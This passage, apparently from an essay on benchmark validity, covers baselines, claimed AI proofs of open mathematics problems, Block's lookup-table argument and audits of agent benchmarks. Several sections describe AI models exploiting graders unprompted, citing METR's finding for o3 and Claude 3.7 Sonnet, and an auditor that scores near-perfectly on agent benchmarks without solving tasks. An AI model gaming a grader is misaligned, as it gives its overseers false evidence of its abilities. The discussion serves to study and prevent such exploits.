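Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That is a fair criticism of Weil's claim, but it gives the model's search too little credit, since the person who kept the list had not found those papers. A retrieval-only agent with access to published mathematics could in principle have matched all 10 results, so they were evidence of good searching and not of new mathematics.

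The same mistake happened two months later. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts, used GPT-5.2 on the listed problems. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and suggested that it was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In early January the pair had a proof of Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

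A search for earlier solutions thus substitutes for the missing baseline, as it did when experts traced AI research proposals to existing papers. Finding an earlier solution shows that retrieval could have been enough, while the strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on who looked and how hard. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that Gemini, run on 700 problems marked open, had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. If the team had counted all 13 solutions as new, more than two thirds of its claimed successes would have been old results.

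### Problems with no known answer

An agent that can only return existing solutions scores zero on problems that have none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of such problems. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were important, difficult and still unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The model has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of mathematics papers.

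The other trivial baselines also score zero. A program that always answered "true" might be right about many of the statements, but it would not provide a proof. More attempts don't help random guessing the way they do on a multiple-choice test, because random text has practically no chance of being a valid proof.

Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. In separate runs with more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

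The 3% score is far stronger evidence of reasoning than a 90% score on problems with published answers, but the scores of zero are weak evidence that the models weren't reasoning. Mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, and writing a proof in Lean can take a huge amount of work even after the proof has been found. An 18-page proof that an OpenAI model found for another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise.

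Once someone publishes a solution to one of the benchmark's problems, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI therefore plans to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest.

The most famous result of this kind is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean.

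A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it proves the right thing. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore covers four points:

1. Experts had checked that the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, was correct.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
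4. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code did not add the result it was supposed to prove as an axiom.

These checks rule out a lenient grader. A remembered answer is not a serious possibility either, because mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years and would have found one in an old journal. Many people already believed the hypothesis was true, but only a proof counts here.

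The proof draws on earlier mathematics, so the case does not show Claude inventing all of the proof's methods. Rubinstein's guide to the proof lists the published results it uses. Proofs normally build on known results, and a retrieval-only agent cannot combine such results into a new one.

A person and a model found the proof together, so the result does not show what Claude could have done without Alpöge. One success also does not show how often such attempts work. Epoch AI complains that companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. The two-in-68 result is less spectacular, but it includes the number of failures.

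A model might solve an open problem by trying every known method until one works. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, partly took this view of the 18-page AI proof that disproved Erdős's "unit distance" conjecture in May 2026. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, he credits AI with being able to try all known methods and to work on difficult ground for longer without being overwhelmed. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Persistence may explain part of the success, but a model that knows every method still has to adapt each one to the problem.

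### New proofs that rest on earlier work

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five experts an AI proof that the quantum version of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a famous prize problem, and no full proof was available for the AI to copy.

The committee withheld the material from the public while it checked the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited".

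The missing credit does not prove copying, because OpenAI could have resolved that complaint by adding citations without changing the mathematics. A claim of reasoning depends on how much of the construction was already in the earlier work. The case resembles the Riemann hypothesis if that work supplied general tools, but if it contained nearly the whole construction, the model did something closer to adapting a worked solution. The committee's short statement does not show which is true. Someone would have to go through the proof and mark which steps were new, which is much harder than checking whether a published answer exists.

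The earlier work may not be public. OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on it with Alpöge, using OpenAI's coding model Codex, and did not know how OpenAI had reconstructed the details of their approach so quickly. Buckmaster asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether its model had been given their private prompts, according to his account in Scientific American. Bubeck said no but, according to Buckmaster, would not say whether its training had included user data.

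Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a denial that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could have influenced the system "in any way, including training". Buckmaster credits much of his own progress to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A search of published papers could have found their work, but not a private conversation with a model. Only OpenAI's records of what the system was trained on and could access would settle whether Buckmaster's prompts influenced it.

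## What a baseline proves and what a benchmark should report

Outsiders seldom see the records that would show how a system reached its answers. They usually have only the system's score and, at best, the scores of a few baselines. These scores don't support several of the conclusions that people commonly draw from them.

### What follows from a baseline's score

A high baseline score shows that a benchmark does not require the capacity it is meant to measure, but not that any particular model lacks that capacity. A model that passes the same 19 airline tasks as τ-bench's null agent may have read every message, checked the policy and refused the request for the right reason.

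A baseline that scores at chance rules out only the shortcut it uses, as Feng and colleagues showed with code words. Kalaitzidis describes a further problem, context blindness. A benchmark made from one fixed family of tasks cannot show whether success would carry over to other tasks, however badly its baselines do.

If a model beats the baseline, something other than the baseline's method must explain at least the difference in scores. That could be the capacity the benchmark is meant to measure, or a shortcut that nobody has tried yet. A score below the baseline does not rule out the capacity, as Finley's tornado forecasts showed.

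For Kalaitzidis, a benchmark also fails if it cannot single out the systems that have the target mechanism. Accuracy on Finley's data would fail this condition, because it ranks the constant forecast first. But almost every test would fail the condition if it were applied strictly, since very different mechanisms can produce the same replies.

### Equal totals, different items

In this invented test of ten items, a trivial baseline and two models all score 60%. A tick marks a right answer.

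| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 6 |
| Model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 6 |
| Model B | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |

Both models have a skill score of 0, but Model A correctly answered only one item that the baseline missed, while Model B correctly answered four. The baseline's shortcut cannot explain those four answers. Comparing score distributions, as Tatarchenko and colleagues did for 3D shapes, would not distinguish the models, because each got six items right and four wrong.

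Cohen's kappa can measure how far two systems succeed and fail on the same items. Model A and the baseline have the same result on eight items out of ten. Two unrelated systems that each score 60% would match on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of items, so

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

Model B matches the baseline on only two items, which gives a kappa of −0.67. Ten items are too few to support a firm conclusion. By chance, an unrelated system with six right answers would share at least five of them with the baseline 12% of the time, and would share only two of them 7% of the time. On a test of several hundred items, differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

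Even close agreement would not prove that Model A uses the shortcut, because items 1 to 5 may be easy. Wrong answers are often more revealing. Suppose each item has four options, and Model A picks the same wrong option as the baseline on items 8, 9 and 10. If all the wrong options were equally tempting, all three matches would happen by chance 1 time in 27. But some wrong options tempt everyone, so a researcher should also check whether people make the same mistakes.

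### Block's lookup table

All of this assumes that the baseline lacks the capacity. A program that always answers "12" obviously lacks it, but this is less obvious for a retrieval-only agent, because it returns answers that somebody once had to think of.

The best-known argument on this point concerns the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that would pass by retrieval alone. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. The machine then works like this:

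1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

Block's machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. Two systems could therefore behave identically even though only one is intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

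Block argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, contrary to the objection that every program owes its intelligence to its programmers. By contrast, if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, somebody had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

When checking a baseline, it is useful to ask whether a person had already supplied its answers. Lewis and colleagues' retrieval agent copies answers that people had supplied for training questions. The brute-force programs on Chollet's puzzles are less clear-cut, because people wrote the grid operations but nobody had written down the combinations that the programs found.

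A second objection is that Block has merely changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answers with the example of Jones, a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems brilliant until people learn his method. We already discount performances that relay someone else's intelligence, so Block has not changed the word's meaning.

The machine would also be too large to build. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test uses 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a definition of intelligence. Some defenders would amend the definition to exclude systems whose search grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block says this concedes his main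 point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine.

A later critic agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. If so, a questioner might be able to tell from its answers alone. Block considers one such question, about the latest news, and replies that a person can be intelligent without knowing the news.

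The size of the lookup table needed to pass a test matters much more when the test is used as evidence of intelligence than when it is used as a definition of it. Block's machine stores every sensible hour-long conversation, which no real computer could do, so a real machine that reliably held such a conversation would have to be doing something besides lookup. But if a benchmark's 1,000 questions have been published, anyone could score 100% with a table of 1,000 entries.

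Claims about inner mechanisms also need their own test. Kalaitzidis proposes that researchers reject the framework in *The Evaluation Trap* if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well as the framework does.

### Morgan's canon

Animal psychologists were arguing about similar questions before Pfungst examined Hans. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called *Morgan's canon*, against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him learn this by pushing his head between the railings in various places and happening to lift the latch. A passer-by who saw only the finished trick might have thought that Tony understood latches.

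Applied to benchmarks, the canon means that researchers should not credit a model with reasoning if a shortcut would explain its score. This is a sensible rule for deciding who has to produce more evidence, but following it can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose that half of 100 models can reason. The reasoners pass a test 90% of the time, and the others pass it 60% of the time by using a shortcut. Then 45 reasoners and 30 others pass, so a model that passes has a 60% chance of being a reasoner. Someone who concluded that none of the 75 can reason would be wrong about 45 of them.

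Without the shortcut, if models that don't reason passed only 5% of the time, a model that passed would have a 95% chance of being one that reasons. The shortcut makes a pass much weaker evidence of reasoning, but not evidence against it.

It can also be hard to say which explanation is simpler. A child who adds five-digit numbers correctly may have learned a short procedure for carrying digits, or may have memorised every such sum, which would take about 8 billion entries. Recalling memorised sums is a lower faculty than arithmetic on Morgan's scale, but it is by far the less plausible explanation here.

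Morgan warned that the simplest explanation need not be true. He later added that his canon does not exclude a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. The same applies to models. GPT-6 Astra has proved results that no mathematician had proved, which makes it more likely that it also reasons on easier problems. A leaky school mathematics test would still be weak evidence that it does.

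### Low scores caused by poor perception

A low score can be as misleading as a high one, since a model may fail a reasoning test because it lacks some other ability. Chollet's grid puzzles are probably an example, because a model that misreads the grid will fail however well it reasons. People see at once that a group of coloured cells forms an object, but they find the same puzzle far harder when it is presented as a list of numbers.

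*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated describing the images from solving the puzzle. First, a model described each image separately, so that no description could reveal a rule linking several images. Then a model received all the images and descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle.

The three tests were Mini-ARC, Bongard-LOGO and ACRE. Mini-ARC is a smaller version of Chollet's puzzles. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver decides which of two groups a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects activate a board.

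| Test | Model | Images only | Images and its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

They attribute these gains solely to better perception, which is too strong a claim. The prompts directed the model to features that people notice, such as objects and their shapes, which may also have hinted at what the rules were about. Writing the descriptions also gave the model extra steps to work with.

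In a second, more convincing experiment on ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 still solved the puzzles, but GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the descriptions. The score rose from 34.5% to 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o scored by itself. Most of the difference between the two models on this test therefore came from how well they read the pictures.

The researchers also read through the models' failures, classified each by the first step that went wrong, and attributed about 80% to perception. On a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles without descriptions, GPT-4o made 39 perception errors and 5 reasoning errors. With descriptions, it made 24 perception errors and 13 reasoning errors. Its reasoning probably did not get worse. Because only the first error counted, the 5 reasoning errors leave out puzzles that GPT-4o misread but would have failed on reasoning even if it had read them correctly. With descriptions, it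 still failed four fifths of Mini-ARC.

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are old models, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Before blaming any model's failure on reasoning, it is still useful to ask the model to describe or copy the grid. If it can't, its failure on the puzzle is not evidence about its reasoning.

### Control runs on Terminal-Bench

A laboratory test needs a *negative control*, which should fail, and a *positive control*, which should succeed. In a benchmark, the null agent is a negative control and a known correct solution is a positive control. Without a known correct solution, there is no way to tell whether a task that every system fails is hard or broken.

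Terminal-Bench gives AI agents jobs to do through a computer's command line. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, audited the records behind its third version, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. Besides 21,219 ordinary attempts, the records include three kinds of control:

- 1,605 runs of the task author's own solution, which should pass
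- 1,309 runs that submit an empty solution, which should fail
- 4,668 runs that tell an agent to pass by any available route, which probe what the grader will accept.

On 125 of the tasks, no ordinary attempt had passed. On a leaderboard, all 125 would count as too hard for current models. The audit gave each task the first description below that fitted.

| What the records show | Tasks |
|---|---|
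| The author's solution fails | 14 |
| Technical faults caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass, but only by getting round the grader | 4 |
| The author's solution passes, and none of the above applies | 78 |
| Too little evidence to tell | 21 |

On one of the 78 tasks, agents failed all 33 attempts, and half of those attempts used more than about 275,000 output tokens. On a task with technical faults, all 18 attempts broke down before the agent did any substantial work. Both tasks have a score of 0%, but only the first score is evidence about the agents.

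The evidence is weaker for some of the 78 tasks than for others. For 53 of them, the author's solution had run only once, and requiring two successful runs would leave 25. A successful run shows only that the grader accepts one correct solution, and the grader might reject others. An empty solution's failure rules out only the simplest leak. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues therefore call the 78 candidates for genuinely unsolved tasks and don't claim that they are intrinsically hard.

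### What the checklists ask for

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. One of its 13 reporting items is to give the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, and another is to give a non-AI baseline, such as the score of human experts. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, six reported a non-AI baseline. Only GAIA reported a trivial agent, and that was a search engine, which is closer to a practical retrieval-only agent. Only MLE-bench reported statistical significance.

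They also show what good reporting might look like, using BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. An earlier check had found errors in 11.65% of a sample of its answer keys. Their example corrects each score for this with

p = e + (1 − 2e) × p₀

where p₀ is the published score and *e* is the share of faulty keys. After the correction, the leading system's 74.9% becomes a range from 66.8% to 71.4%, and its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th.

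With p₀ = 0, this formula gives p = 11.65%, so the null agent would get credit for nearly 12% of the questions without doing anything. The formula assumes that faulty keys are as likely to mark a right answer wrong as to mark a wrong answer right, but an empty answer is wrong whatever the key contains. The ranges are a good idea, but low scores need a different correction.

The second checklist, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley, 2026), focuses on cheating and has 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. The largest group has six questions on separating the agent from the grader. Designers should run the grader outside the agent's environment, keep reference answers out of the agent's reach, and check before scoring that the grading scripts are intact. Under other items, they should test the scoring rules with answers that ought to fail and count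 crashed tasks in the total.

One item is that designers should run a null agent on every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw. This is stricter than the single overall figure that Zhu and colleagues request, and more useful, because it identifies the faulty tasks. On τ-bench's airline tasks, it would have flagged all 19 that the null agent passed, and the designers could then have repaired the grader and kept the tasks.

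The Berkeley team also built an automated auditor to look for scoring loopholes. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a task. These results, like those from the constant replies that misled AI judges, don't show that ordinary entries cheated. But some models do exploit graders unprompted. The team cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more than 30% of runs.

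Neither checklist includes partial-input baselines or the best possible retrieval-only agent. A benchmark could satisfy both checklists even if a model can answer some questions without the picture or copy some answers from the training set.

### A table for reporting scores

A short table could fill most of these gaps. The example below is for an invented benchmark of 400 questions about charts, with short written answers and a separate training set. The last column lists the information needed to interpret each score.

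| System | Score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Null agent (always answers "2") | 9% | The reply, and how the researchers chose it |
| Random agent (draws a training answer) | 3% | Number of attempts |
| Partial-input baseline (no chart) | 24% | Which model, and what it did not receive |
| Practical retrieval (copies the answer to the most similar training question) | 18% | The collection and the search method |
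| Best-possible retrieval (any training answer) | 55% | Size of the collection |
| Model | 71% | Attempts, tools and training cut-off date |
| People | 92% | Who they were and how long they had |

Each gap between two rows answers a different question.

- *Null or random agent to partial-input baseline (9% to 24%).* The wording of the questions is worth about 15 points without the chart, through either general knowledge or giveaway patterns.
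- *Partial-input baseline to model (24% to 71%).* The model got at least 47% of the questions right that the baseline missed. The chart is the likely reason if both rows use the same model, but not if the baseline is a much weaker one.
- *Practical to best-possible retrieval (18% to 55%).* A better search of the same collection could gain up to 37 points. If the model had scored 45%, its total could not show whether it was reading charts or retrieving answers well.
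- *Best-possible retrieval to model (55% to 71%).* At least 16% of the questions, or 64 of them, are ones that the model got right although their answers are not in the training set. Copying from that set cannot explain these.
- *Model to people (71% to 92%).* The model still does worse than people on these questions, possibly because it misreads the charts. The 8% that people miss may include faulty answer keys.

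If the benchmark is meant to measure chart reading, the floor is 24%, the score without access to the charts. The model's score of 71% then gives a skill score of (71 − 24) / (100 − 24) = 0.62, compared with 0.89 for people. Best-possible retrieval scores above 24% but is not the floor, because it has access to the answers.

With 400 questions, the model's 71% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way from chance alone. Publishing results for each question along with the totals would let other researchers compare systems question by question. Benchmarks for agents should also include a row for the author's own solution, which should score 100%.

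Some rows will not suit every benchmark. The row for best-possible retrieval is useless on a multiple-choice test, and a test of original stories has no single true answer for the retrieval agent to match. In those cases, it is better to leave the row empty and explain why than to report a meaningless number.

### Costs and objections

Reporting these baselines takes extra work, though often not much. The null and random agents cost almost nothing to run because they don't need a language model. In the Terminal-Bench records, agents cost $105,933 over about 25,900 trials, or roughly $4 per trial, while the only expense for an empty submission is the computing time to grade it. A partial-input baseline costs about as much as testing one more model. Best-possible retrieval means comparing every test answer with every item in the collection, which is quick for short texts and slow for 3D shapes.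 Human scores are usually the most expensive to collect, but many benchmarks already report them.

Most of this work has to be done only once. GuacaMol reported its dummy baselines with the benchmark, so later researchers could compare their own systems without rerunning the baselines. If the tasks or the grader change, the baselines have to be run again.

A more serious worry is that benchmark makers will adjust their items until the known baselines fail, which may not improve the items.

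Wang and colleagues' experiments at Berkeley show that blocking known exploits doesn't necessarily make a benchmark secure. After one round of repairs, the auditor's original exploits almost stopped working. But when the auditor searched again, it found new ones, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The repairs lasted where the benchmark already kept the agent and the grader well apart. On those four benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and on two of them to zero.

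Benchmark makers can guard against this by using some baselines to design the benchmark and reporting the scores of others. If they filter questions with one text-only model, they should report the score of a different one. They could also ask an outside group to write a new baseline once the items are final. A published baseline can still mislead if later makers learn to design around it, so the set of baselines needs to change from time to time.

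Floors set by the simplest baselines matter less when the best models score close to 100%. If a model scores 98% and a null agent scores 38%, the model's skill is 0.97, almost the same as its raw score, and doing nothing can't explain the other 60 points. With a floor of 95%, however, the same model's skill would be only 0.6.

Partial-input baselines can rise as models improve, because models with more background knowledge can answer more questions without the images. GPT-4o correctly answered about half of the MMMU questions it was given without images. If a newer model got 90% without the images and 98% with them, its 98% would mostly reflect prior knowledge. Researchers should therefore rerun this baseline with current models instead of quoting an old figure.

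Retrieval matters most when scores are near the maximum. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are public, the best possible retrieval-only agent scores 100%, so no model can beat it. A score of 98% could then come from recall or excellent reasoning, and only testing on new questions can distinguish the two.
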